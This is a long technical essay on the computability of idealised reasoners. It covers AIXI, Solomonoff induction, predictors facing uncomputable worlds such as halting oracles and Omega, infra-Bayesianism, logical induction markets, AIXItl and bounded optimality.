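| Almost optimal AIXI, with the revised definition | Limit-computable, not computable on some reference machines |
| Almost optimal agent that already knows its computable environment | Computable, if the discount function is |

Removing the programs that get stuck makes Solomonoff's distribution harder to approximate. A program keeps printing forever only if it prints a first bit, a second bit, and so on, and deciding whether it will print each bit is a halting problem.

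Hutter's original definition of AIXI's value has the same difficulty, because it counts only the futures in which the environment never stops. The definition also leads to bad choices. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment stops, while another gives a tiny reward and the environment continues for ever, the agent takes the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter's revised definition adds up rewards as they arrive, whether or not the environment later stops.

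Ties between actions create another obstacle. Suppose two actions are each worth exactly 0.5. A program might estimate their values as 0.48 and 0.49, then as 0.497 and 0.495, and the higher estimate could keep switching between them forever. Either action would be correct, but the program would never settle on one. An agent that accepts a small loss ε can avoid this, for instance by changing its choice only when another action looks better by a clear margin. The main result of *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) is a limit-computable agent of this almost optimal kind.

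They also say that AIXI itself is not limit-computable, but their proof of this uses the original definition of value. Under the revised definition, they show that ties make perfect play impossible to compute in the limit in at least one environment. For AIXI, they prove only that on some reference machine it is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem, which doesn't rule out limit-computability because a limit-computable agent can be that hard.

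### What an approximation can promise

A limit-computable ideal has an anytime algorithm, which is a program that can be stopped at any moment for its current answer. That answer will be close to the right one if the program has run for long enough. Leike and Hutter argue that every ideal should have such an algorithm, and that an ideal without one would be "useless to guide practical research".

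One of their constructions shows how little the standard guarantees to an agent that has to act. They choose a reference machine that gives a large weight to an environment with a numbered series of signals. After the nth signal, one action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the nth program on some list halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The values of the two actions always differ by more than 1/9, so even an agent allowed to fall 1/9 short of the best value must choose correctly. An anytime algorithm can recommend the first action and switch to the second if the program halts, so its final recommendation is right for every signal. But an agent that has to act after a billion steps of computation cannot tell whether a program that is still running would halt one step later.

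Sterkenburg points out that issuing any prediction requires deciding when to stop improving the estimate. A machine can carry out the method only if a program makes that decision, for example by allowing 2^t steps for the t-th bit. But then the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The program that defeats a predictor by running it needs at least as much time as the predictor does, so a predictor that uses a lot of computation well might fail only on sequences that also take a lot of computation to produce. But Laplace's rule fails on 101010..., so a poor approximation can fail even on a simple sequence. Sterkenburg adds that one can present any computable predictor as an approximation of Solomonoff's by choosing a suitable reference machine and suitable limits on the calculation. The advice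 to approximate the ideal is therefore of little help in choosing between two programs.

### Is there a universal method?

Defenders can accept all these theorems and still consider Solomonoff's definition the best available compromise. The predictor it defines is not computable, but it learns every computable pattern, and a program can approach each of its predictions in the limit. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka pointed out in 1965 that, by Putnam's own argument, an optimal strategy could not be computable, so it seems unfair to reject one for being uncomputable.

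Sterkenburg answers that one could just as well call the compromise unsatisfactory on both counts. It falls short of computability, and it covers a strange class of semimeasures that nobody would have chosen to describe the world or the possible prediction methods. If Putnam's conditions really are requirements, the right conclusion is that no universal prediction method exists. Dropping computability and requiring only that a method learn every computable pattern doesn't justify the compromise either. A plain mixture of all computable distributions also meets that requirement, and its predictions for 0 and 1 add up to one without rescaling.

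Sterkenburg seems to be right about Putnam's question, which concerned a machine that could do the work of a scientist. Hintikka's reply explains why the optimum can't be reached, but it doesn't turn the optimum into a method. Solomonoff induction can still serve as a specification, since a specification only has to define the right answer. It is an unusual specification because no program, fast or slow, returns Solomonoff's predictions, whereas the slow sorting program that tries every ordering eventually returns the sorted list, and a faster program can return the same list. Any real predictor must therefore depart from Solomonoff's specification somewhere.

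### More powerful than everything it models

AIXI is not computable, for a closely related reason. Leike and Hutter suppose that some program computes AIXI's actions. An environment could then run that program too. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever after the agent first does anything else. This environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some prior weight, say 1/1,000. As AIXI kept receiving 0, it would learn to predict this accurately, and its expected reward from following its own policy would eventually fall below 1/1,000 per step. But its expected reward from deviating would be at least 1/1,000 per step, because the environment has matched every observation so far and so has kept at least its original weight. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's actions.

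The argument works on any reference machine, so no computable environment can compute AIXI's actions. The same is true of any deterministic agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal. Similarly, no program that generates a computable sequence can compute Solomonoff's predictor. Adding a halting oracle would allow a stronger predictor to learn the sequences that defeat Solomonoff's, but that predictor would need more than the oracle to calculate its own predictions. The universal mixture belongs to the class of semimeasures it combines, but the predictor and the agent built from it require more computing power than any computable process they are guaranteed to learn.

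## What if the world is not computable?

Solomonoff's predictor converges to the true probabilities if the source of its data is computable, but nobody knows whether the world is computable. How much this matters depends on what the predictor is supposed to achieve. Some readers take Solomonoff induction to assume a computable world, so that each program is a possible description of the world and the predictor learns to predict as the correct one does. Others treat the programs as competing prediction methods, and ask only that the predictor do nearly as well as the best of them. Sterkenburg calls the first aim reliability and the second optimality.

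Optimality requires no assumption about the world, because the restriction to computable forecasters reflects a limit on what people can build. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature was not under the same computability restrictions as statisticians. *Embedded Agency* likewise interprets AIXI as assuming that "all possible algorithms are computable, not that the world is".

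### Which guarantees survive

The convergence theorem does not apply to an uncomputable source, but the regret bound, which holds on every sequence, can sometimes replace it.

Suppose a coin lands on 1 with a fixed probability whose digits no program can print. The mixture does not contain this coin, but it does contain Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability from the tosses so far. If n tosses include m ones, Laplace's rule gives the sequence a probability of 1/((n + 1) × C), where C is the number of sequences of n tosses with m ones. Those C sequences are equally probable for any coin, so the true probability of each is at most 1/C. Laplace's rule therefore loses at most log₂(n + 1) bits compared with someone who knows the coin's probability, or about 20 bits in a million tosses. If the rule's program takes 16 bits, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 36 bits by the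 same comparison. On average, the squared errors in its probabilities then add up to at most about 12.5, so a typical error is at most about a third of a percentage point. The predictor can learn an uncomputable fact about the world if some program can learn it.

If the source is not computable, however, nothing guarantees that the predictions approach any particular value. Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal predictors of Solomonoff's kind, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

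### A box that answers every halting question

Wei Dai (2005), in a mailing list post titled *is induction unformalizable?*, tells a story in which these two readings seem to lead to different decisions. Aliens offer to sell people black boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. Many people are ready to buy. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses the universal prior, which gives zero probability to such boxes, so it announces that the sample must have answered every question correctly by chance. Dai concludes that this prior does not fully capture our intuitive idea of induction, since some evidence could persuade people that uncomputable phenomena exist.

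The AI is right that no hypothesis in the mixture describes a true halting oracle. If the questions come in a fixed computable order, no program prints the entire sequence of correct answers. But a short program can print the first million answers, so the AI is wrong to conclude that they must be luck.

Suppose that k of the first N programs eventually halt. A program that contains the numbers N and k can run all N programs in parallel until k of them have stopped. The others will never halt, so it can then print all N answers. The mathematician Janis Barzdins published a result based on this idea in 1968. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) gives the bound on the program's length as log₂ N bits plus a constant when N is already known. When N is not known, the bound is 2 log₂ N bits plus a constant, according to *Kolmogorov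 complexity and computably enumerable sets* (Barmpalias and Li, 2011). The same paper reports that in 1996 Martin Kummer found a set of questions that needs this much for infinitely many values of N.

A million answers can therefore be encoded in about 40 bits, plus a constant for the instructions that run the programs in parallel. If this constant is 300 bits, the predictor's total loss on the million answers is at most about 340 bits. There can be no more than 340 answers for which it gives the correct one a probability of one half or less. Each doubling of the number of questions adds only about two bits to the bound, so the average loss per answer shrinks towards zero.

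Pure chance explains the data far worse. It gives 1,000 correct answers a probability of 2^−1000, while the program for those answers is only about 320 bits long. The predictor would come to favour hypotheses in which the box is an ordinary computer that runs each program for a vast but limited number of steps before it answers "never halts". The scientists could not rule out all such computers by experiment either. They may prefer to call the box an oracle because that explanation is simpler and never needs revising, whereas the predictor must occasionally switch to a computer with a higher limit.

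The scientists would presumably choose their own questions, and they might be able to ask about any program of up to 1,000 bits. The number of those programs that halt takes about 1,000 bits to write down, and a program containing that number could answer every question. At one question an hour, the box takes six weeks to give 1,000 answers, and until then this bound on the predictor's loss is no better than the loss from guessing. The predictor could still do well before then if many of the questions were easy.

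Dai returned to the subject in his 2009 post *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Yudkowsky replied that Solomonoff's mixture includes a person's reasoning about uncomputable things. If a program can imitate the person who comes to trust the box, the predictor's total loss exceeds that person's by at most the length of the program. Abram Demski called this a good point, but added that the argument does not single out Solomonoff's distribution, because other uncomputable distributions dominate it.

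Encoding the answers in so few bits also requires unlimited computing time. Daylight and colleagues report a second part of Barzdins's result, which covers programs that must finish within some computable time limit. For some list of halting questions, the shortest such program always grows in proportion to N, whatever the limit. The ideal predictor can therefore handle an uncomputable sequence using few bits, while a program with a time limit would need a fixed fraction of a bit for every answer.

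### The digits of Omega

Other uncomputable sequences are much more expensive. Chaitin's Omega, named after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is the probability that a universal machine will halt if coin flips supply its program. (The machine must be one on which no complete program is the beginning of another.) In symbols,

Ω = Σ_p 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p that halt.

The first n binary digits of Omega determine which programs of up to n bits halt. To find them, we can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−|p|) to a total whenever a program p halts. Once the total reaches the number formed by those n digits, no other program of n bits or fewer can halt, because it would push the total above Omega. Twenty digits therefore determine which of the roughly two million binary strings of up to 20 bits are programs that halt. The halting answers are so compressible because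 Omega's digits contain the same information with almost no repetition, which is also why the digits themselves can't be compressed much further.

Omega is random in the sense that Barmpalias and Li attribute to Levin and Chaitin. There is a constant c such that, for every n, the shortest program for Omega's first n digits has at least n − c bits. Solomonoff's predictor therefore loses about one bit per digit, as it would on fair coin flips, and no computable predictor can beat it by more than a constant number of bits in total.

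A commenter on the forum post *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* gives a harder version of Dai's story. The aliens sell a sheet of paper that they claim shows the first thousand digits of Omega. People verify the first few digits quickly and a few more over the next generations. The commenter argues that Solomonoff induction would still give each new digit only a 50% chance of being correct, no matter how many earlier digits had been right.

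That would be true if the digits arrived one after another without the sheet. But the sheet is already in the predictor's data, so a short program can predict that every verified digit will match the one on the paper, without any information about Omega. The predictor's total loss on the verified digits is therefore at most a constant plus a few bits to mark where the sheet ends. If people can verify only a handful of digits, that may be too few to overcome the initial doubt, but enough verified digits would overcome it.

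An uncomputable world therefore need not ruin prediction. Its answers may be almost as easy to predict as a computable pattern, and even Omega is no harder than coin flips.

### What can go wrong without the true hypothesis

A predictor can, however, predict the next digit well and still have a bad belief about the distant future. For example, a stream might consist of runs of 1s separated by single 0s. The first run is as long as the longest run of 1s that any 10-bit program can print before stopping. The second run is the same for 100-bit programs, the third for 1,000-bit programs, and so on. No program can calculate all these lengths.

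Near the end of the 1,000-bit run, any program that has matched the data and will still print another 0 must be roughly 1,000 bits long, because a much shorter one could not count that far. But a program of little more than 110 bits can print the two earlier runs and then 1s forever. This program has so much more weight that the predictor assigns almost no probability to another 0 ever appearing. When the 0 does come, the predictor's loss is several hundred bits, which is negligible when spread over so many digits. The error still matters if the predictor's user has staked everything on there never being another 0. Someone who had guessed the rule would have expected one, although they could not have said when.

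*Embedded Agency* lists several things besides predictive accuracy that can fail when the true source is not among a reasoner's hypotheses. For one, the reasoner's posterior probabilities may swing back and forth forever. Suppose a reasoner considers only two coins, one that lands on 1 with a probability of 0.4 and one with a probability of 0.6, while the real coin is fair. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the second coin by 1.5, and each 0 divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, one digit will typically be ahead by about a hundred, so the reasoner will favour one of the wrong coins by about 10^17 to 1. Later the other digit will take the lead, and the reasoner will become just as confident in the other coin.

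This reasoner is also poorly calibrated. It gives a probability of about 60% to events that happen half the time. Estimates of averages can be even worse. For example, an insurer whose hypotheses leave out earthquakes can underestimate the average annual claim by any amount.

A reasoner can make accurate predictions and still be wrong about hidden quantities and causes. If a thermometer reads five degrees too high and every hypothesis assumes it is correct, the reasoner can predict every reading and always be wrong about the temperature. Similarly, a reasoner with no concept of air pressure may notice that the barometer falls before a storm and conclude that the barometer causes the storm.

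Solomonoff's mixture includes hypotheses about fair coins, earthquakes, inaccurate thermometers and air pressure, so a missing hypothesis would not cause it to make these particular mistakes. The examples show the kinds of mistakes the regret bound still allows when the right hypothesis is missing.

The regret bound covers AIXI's predictions but not its actions. According to *Embedded Agency*, the positive results about action, including the asymptotic optimality of Thompson sampling, all assume realizability. It is unknown whether AIXI does well in an uncomputable world.

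### Perhaps physics is computable

The simplest response is that the problem will never arise. Soares says that the Standard Model of particle physics currently seems computable to any finite precision. A program can handle quantum randomness by calculating the probabilities, even if it cannot predict the outcomes. A commenter on Dai's later post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* suggests assuming that no relevant physics is uncomputable, because otherwise we might as well give up.

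Soares is reluctant to build the assumption that the world is computable into a definition of ideal reasoning. The world looked Newtonian to scientists of earlier centuries, and a system meant to surpass its programmers' scientific knowledge should not have to take their physics for granted. The assumption may well be true, but a person who makes it can later abandon it, whereas a Solomonoff inductor cannot, because a hypothesis with zero weight in the prior stays at zero whatever the evidence.

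Even if the universe were computable, an agent inside it would be too small to hold a complete hypothesis about it. *Embedded Agency* uses uncomputable physics mainly to illustrate this larger difficulty.

### Adding more powerful computers

Another response is to enlarge the class of hypotheses. If the programs in the mixture could consult a halting oracle, one of them would describe the aliens' box, and another would print all the digits of Omega. But none of them could solve the halting problem for machines with halting oracles, so the new prior would give zero probability to a box that did. Dai points out that the same problem arises however powerful the computers are.

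He had once hoped to skip the hierarchy by measuring complexity in the language of set theory. An object's weight would depend on the length of its shortest set-theoretic description, whether or not any machine could produce the object. This covers far more than oracles do, but it still gives zero weight to a device that can decide the truth of every statement of set theory. By a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, no formula in that language can define such a device.

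*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* adds an argument based on Berry's paradox. For any probability distribution P over the whole numbers, there is a smallest number x to which P gives a probability below some extremely small threshold. That description of x is short, so a prior that favours everything with a short description should give x a much higher probability than P does. This holds for every P, so no distribution can favour all short descriptions.

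One commenter objects that Solomonoff induction would not count this as a description, because it cannot be used to compute x. Dai agrees, but asks how we can be sure that no physical process could find x and show it to us. His argument shows that every fixed prior has blind spots. People may have them too, because the same construction applies to anyone whose probabilities are determined by fixed rules. Dai leaves open whether induction cannot be formalized, nobody has found the right formalism, or our intuition is mistaken.

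### Hypotheses that leave some questions open

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything the agent might observe. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis is a set of such distributions, so it can describe one regularity in the world and allow everything else to vary. The agent scores each policy by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

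Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each halting question it answers correctly and 0 otherwise. It can ask the aliens' box first, which subtracts 0.1 from its reward. Its hypothesis is that the box is right with probability at least 95% on every question, and that the correct answers may follow any pattern.

| Policy | Lowest expected reward per question |
|---|---|
| Always answer "halts" | 0 |
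| Always answer "never halts" | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 0.5 |
| Pay for the box's answer and repeat it | 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 |

The agent consults the box without a hypothesis about its answers and without deciding whether it is an oracle or a computer running for a very long time. The set can be described in one sentence, even though it includes distributions that no program can compute. The true world can therefore belong to a simple hypothesis even if the world itself is uncomputable or too complex for the agent.

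An agent can also start with several such sets and give each a prior weight. Kosoy and Appel had to modify Bayes's rule for this. If the agent updated every distribution in a set separately, it might get halfway through the plan that had looked best at the start and then abandon it. So their rule also tracks the reward the policy would have earned in histories that did not happen.

The theory aims for an agent that eventually earns about as much as it could have guaranteed itself if it had known from the start which set contained the true environment. In the example, that is 0.85 per question. The guarantee stays at 0.85 even if the box is always right, in which case repeating its answers earns 0.9.

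Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved bounds of this kind for a version of the slot-machine problem in which each lever has a set of possible distributions and an adversary picks one on every pull. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), she and Appel extended the theory to a much wider range of decision problems, where the adversary can respond to everything that has happened so far. The upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, but they are close enough to determine which problems allow an agent's total regret to grow more slowly than time raised to some fixed power below one. The bounds do not cover how much computation the agent would need.

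Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but still requires at least one of the agent's sets to contain the true environment. Including the set of all possible environments would ensure this, but every policy has the same worst case in that set. If the box might always be wrong, paying for its answer and repeating it has a guaranteed value of −0.1, and flipping a coin is better. Somebody therefore still has to choose the hypotheses and their weights, and the hypotheses must be broad enough to include the truth but narrow enough to favor some policies over others. Kosoy's later infra-Bayesian physicalism adapts the approach to agents that are part of the world they reason about.

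## What do the ideals say about thinking with limited time?

A reasoner can have the right hypothesis and still not know what it predicts, because working out the prediction takes time. Suppose a safe opens when someone enters the two prime factors of the number on its door. If the number is 8,051, the code is 83 and 97. A person who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can find the code at once by computing 90 − 7 and 90 + 7. Others will have to try one divisor after another. If the number has six hundred digits, no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer find the factors within a human lifetime, even though the number determines them.

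### Certain of every consequence

AIXI can be uncertain whether this safe works that way, so it divides its probability among programs that describe different locks. But its equation uses the actual output of each program, so for every program that describes a factoring lock, AIXI already has the right code. Similarly, Solomonoff's predictor can be uncertain about which program is producing its data, but never about what a given program will print. Knowing all the logical consequences of one's beliefs without having to compute them is called logical omniscience.

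Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Under standard probability theory, a reasoner can be unsure which machine is in the box, but a reasoner who knows the machine cannot be unsure where the ball will land.

A real reasoner has to decide whether to search for the code. Suppose a day's search costs 10 and has a 5% chance of success. The search is worthwhile if the safe contains 1,000, but not if it contains 100. Standard probability theory doesn't allow the 5%, because the number and the search method determine whether the search will succeed. A logically omniscient reasoner would therefore give success a probability of 0 or 1. Leonard Savage made a similar point in 1967 about a bet on a remote digit of π. His own theory required the bettor to work out the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

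Logical omniscience also changes how evidence supports a new theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity gave the right orbit, physicists counted this old observation as strong support. Solomonoff's predictor would have had no such discovery to make, because a program for general relativity would have been in its mixture from the start and would have gained weight as each observation came in.

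### The trouble with giving probabilities to theorems

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. If one statement implies another, the laws of probability require the second to be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A mathematical truth follows from any statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7. A reasoner who obeys the laws must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

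In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker requirement, under which an implication constrains people's probabilities only once they know about it. This allows uncertainty about the digit, but does not determine how probable a statement should be before anyone has proved or refuted it. Someone who was 99% sure of every unproved conjecture could satisfy the requirement by correcting each mistake as soon as they learned of a refutation.

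Nor can a program avoid the difficulty by computing a perfect set of probabilities in advance. Call an assignment of probabilities coherent if it gives every theorem a probability of 1 and otherwise obeys the usual laws. Suppose a program could compute a coherent assignment for all sentences of arithmetic, with the standard axioms, known as Peano arithmetic, as its starting point. A second program could then use it as follows:

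1. It goes through all the sentences in order, and for each one it will accept either the sentence or its negation.
2. The probability of everything accepted so far is above zero. It is also the sum of two probabilities, one for adding the new sentence and one for adding its negation, so at least one of these is above zero.
3. The program calculates both more and more accurately until it can confirm that one of them is above zero. It accepts that option and moves on.

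The program would settle every question of arithmetic without contradicting itself or the axioms, because a contradiction has a probability of zero. But no program can do this, by J. Barkley Rosser's stronger version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A computable reasoner can therefore approach coherent beliefs, but its beliefs can never all be coherent at once.

Some attractive sets of beliefs cannot even be approximated. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and three co-authors defined a prior that assigns probability 1 to a general law, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", once every instance has been confirmed. The same year, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can approximate a prior with this property if the prior also avoids certainty about unproved statements and meets a weak form of coherence.

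A reasoner could also start with a computable prior and apply Bayes's rule whenever a new proof arrives, but Demski showed in 2016 that somebody who chooses the order of the proofs can then push its beliefs up and down forever. Suppose the reasoner gives a probability of 1/2 to a statement A that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The manipulator finds a theorem B that the reasoner has not seen proved and considers only 50% likely if A is true. Since B is a theorem, "A implies B" is one too, and the manipulator presents a proof of that alone. This rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which had a probability of 1/4, so the probability of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The manipulator then finds another theorem, C, that the reasoner considers only 50% likely if A is false, and proves that "not A" implies C, which returns the probability of A to 1/2.

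Suitable theorems never run out, because no program can give every theorem a probability above 1/2 and every refutable statement a probability below 1/2. The manipulation works because the reasoner considers only what each proof shows and ignores why it has seen that proof rather than another. Sam Eisenstat later found a prior that resists this manipulation by including beliefs about how the proofs are selected.

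### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction takes a different approach, based on betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair but that together lose them money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that a rational person's beliefs should not allow one. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that this is too much to ask of a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker can make a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. For example, anyone who has factored the number on the safe can win every bet about its code. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no bookmaker with limited computing time can win without limit.

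In the model, the reasoner sets prices for logical sentences every day and must buy or sell at those prices. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if false, so a price of 0.75 expresses a belief of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems. On day n, for example, it might output every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a rule that turns the date and the prices so far into orders to buy and sell. Only efficient traders count, meaning those that compute their orders for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The orders must also change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

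Some shares never pay out, because the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence. A trader's holdings therefore have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" that the theorems published so far do not rule out by elementary logic. Suppose a trader spends 5 on ten shares in one sentence at 0.20 each and ten in another at 0.30 each. If the deductive process later publishes the theorem that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are worth at least 10 under every remaining assignment, even if nobody can ever tell which sentence is true.

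A trader exploits the market if these valuations have a lower bound but no upper bound. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader has never risked more than 50, and it gains 0.50 every day from then on. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and a reasoner whose prices meet the criterion is called a logical inductor.

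Many properties of good reasoning follow from this requirement. For example, the price of every sentence converges over time. If a price fell below 0.40 and rose above 0.60 infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one, earning at least 0.20 each time and never risking more than 0.40.

Another property, called provability induction, lets the reasoner become confident in claims before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The claim can be proved for each input by running the program, but this takes much longer for each successive input. Writing down the claim for the nth input is easy, so an efficient trader can look up its price on day n. If the price is below 0.99, the trader buys a share and waits for the proof before buying again. A trader that could do this infinitely many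 times would exploit the market. After some day, the price of the nth claim on day n must therefore stay at or above 0.99, even if its proof will take another million years. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

When efficient traders can find no pattern, a logical inductor learns the frequencies. If the late digits of π are as hard to predict as they look, it eventually gives "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a logical inductor's limiting prices dominate Solomonoff's universal distribution. Unlike Solomonoff's distribution, these prices also give positive probability to the sequences that encode complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic.

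### Building the market

The criterion would be of little interest if no program could satisfy it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can, by making the market play against a combination of all the efficient traders:

1. The algorithm lists every efficient trader by pairing each program with each possible time limit and stopping any program that exceeds its limit. On day n it considers the first n traders on the list.
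2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scales down any order that might lose more than a copy has left.
3. It combines all the copies into one large trading firm. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), which limits the firm's total possible losses to 2. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it makes a fixed fraction of that trader's trades.
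4. On day n it sets prices at which the firm's trades that day can gain at most 2^(−n), whichever sentences turn out to be true. The firm's gains over all days therefore add up to less than 1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader in it.

Such prices exist because the traders' orders vary continuously with the prices. Suppose only two traders care about a sentence. At a price of p, one orders 2 × (0.9 − p) shares and the other orders 0.3 − p, where a negative number means selling. Their orders cancel at a price of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.3 with the first trader given twice the weight. With many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation by trying one list of prices after another.

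Solomonoff's predictor combines programs in much the same way, but it requires their true outputs, which may be impossible to compute. Setting the market's prices only requires working out how traders with limited computing time will respond to them.

### What the market does not promise

The guarantees all concern what happens eventually. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if its first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense, because a trader can gain only a limited amount in a million days. The criterion therefore gives no guidance on what to believe about this safe today.

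A better algorithm cannot put a computable limit on the waiting time either. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any level below 1, such as 0.99, a day after which the sentence's price must be above that level if the sentence is a theorem. A second program could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the price was still too low after one of the deadlines. Exactly one of these searches would succeed, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem always settles below 1. No program can decide which sentences are theorems, so none can compute these deadlines.

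Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It searches for prices by brute force and checks every relevant combination of truth values. They also say it is "not a decision-making algorithm". It doesn't choose which sentences are worth thinking about, so even if it gave the right probability that a search would find the code, something else would have to decide whether to search.

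*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer (2023), fills part of this gap. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions, which may include bets on digits of π. The agent's hypotheses are efficient programs that recommend an option and predict its reward. The agent must keep testing every hypothesis and follow those that predict high rewards and deliver them. If no efficient program can find a pattern in the outcomes of a series of bets, the agent learns to value each bet at its average payoff. But this guarantee, too, holds only in the long run, and an agent that can learn only by testing may not survive a test that goes badly.

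### A fixed budget for every move

Hutter had proposed AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, much earlier. It is named after two numbers that the designer chooses, t and l. AIXItl considers only programs that are at most l bits long, and each program may take at most t steps per cycle.

Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Before its first move, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs that it can prove never overestimate their expected reward under AIXI's universal mixture. Without this check, a program could control AIXItl's actions by always outputting a very high estimate. In every cycle, AIXItl runs each remaining program for up to t steps and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

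*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says that AIXItl is "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent with the same limits on time and length. "Effectively" means that the comparison uses the rewards that programs can justifiably claim. A superb chess program is excluded if it makes no claim, or if there is no short enough proof that it doesn't overstate its reward. AIXItl may therefore play worse than such a program, even one within both limits.

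There are about 2^l programs of up to l bits, so each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, not counting the initial search for proofs. Suppose l is 100, which is enough for about twelve characters of text, and t is a billion. Each cycle then takes about 10^39 steps, or about 40 trillion years on a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second.

One could choose smaller limits. If that computer has one second per move and t is still a billion, l can be at most about 30, so AIXItl would choose among programs less than four characters long. The same computer could use that second to run a single well-designed program of several gigabytes. AIXItl uses nearly all of its computation to run programs whose output it will discard. It also uses as much computation on an easy decision as on a hard one, so its definition doesn't help an agent that has one second and must decide what to calculate.

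A commenter on the forum post *Embedded World-Models* argues that this weakness affects a whole family of ideals. Each starts with a set of practical strategies and defines ideal behaviour as searching the set and following whatever does best. Solomonoff induction does this for computable predictors, and the logical induction algorithm does it for efficient traders. But the search requires too much computation to be one of the practical strategies. Anything we can build is a single member of the set, so any averaging or preference for simplicity it can manage happens inside that member. On this view, the ideal describes only the extra benefit of doing these things on a scale that no practical program can reach.

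Another commenter replies that chess programs search a few moves ahead and then apply a rough formula, which is clearly a shortened version of the ideal search. The critic answers with an analogy to calculating π. Many infinite series add up to π, but some get close in far fewer terms than others. Ten terms of the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … give about 3.04, while ten terms of each of the two series in John Machin's 1706 formula give about fourteen correct decimal places. Both are shortened versions of the same ideal, so we can't use the ideal to explain why one works better. The critic seems right about this. We can't tell from a definition of the best possible result what to leave out when time is short, and chess programmers needed decades of experience with scoring formulas and pruning in addition to the theory of game trees.

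### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a specification in 1995 that includes the limits from the start. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that fits the same machine would do better on average in the intended environment:

p* = argmax_{p ∈ P(M)} V(p, M, E).

Here P(M) is the set of programs that can run on machine M, and V(p, M, E) is the expected utility of running program p on M in environments drawn from E. V depends on what happens when p actually runs, so a program that computes for too long before acting gets a lower value.

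Suppose a machine is offered a series of safes, each containing a prize of 10. Searching costs 1 an hour, and each offer lasts ten hours. Half of the safes have short numbers, which the machine can factor in an hour. The others have long numbers, which it cannot factor before the offer ends. Checking the length of a number costs 0.1.

| Program | Short number | Long number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
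| Never search | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search until the offer ends | 9 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Search for one hour, then stop | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Check the length, search only if it is short | 8.9 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

A logically omniscient agent would earn 10 from every safe, but no program on this machine can do that. If these are the only four programs that fit, the last one is bounded optimal. The designer has already worked out whether searching is worthwhile, so the program doesn't have to. This avoids an infinite regress in which an agent has to think about how long to think, and then about how long to think about that.

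The exact optimum is usually too hard to find, since rearranging a few instructions might always save another microsecond. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine k times as fast, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine. The number k must be the same for all these problems.

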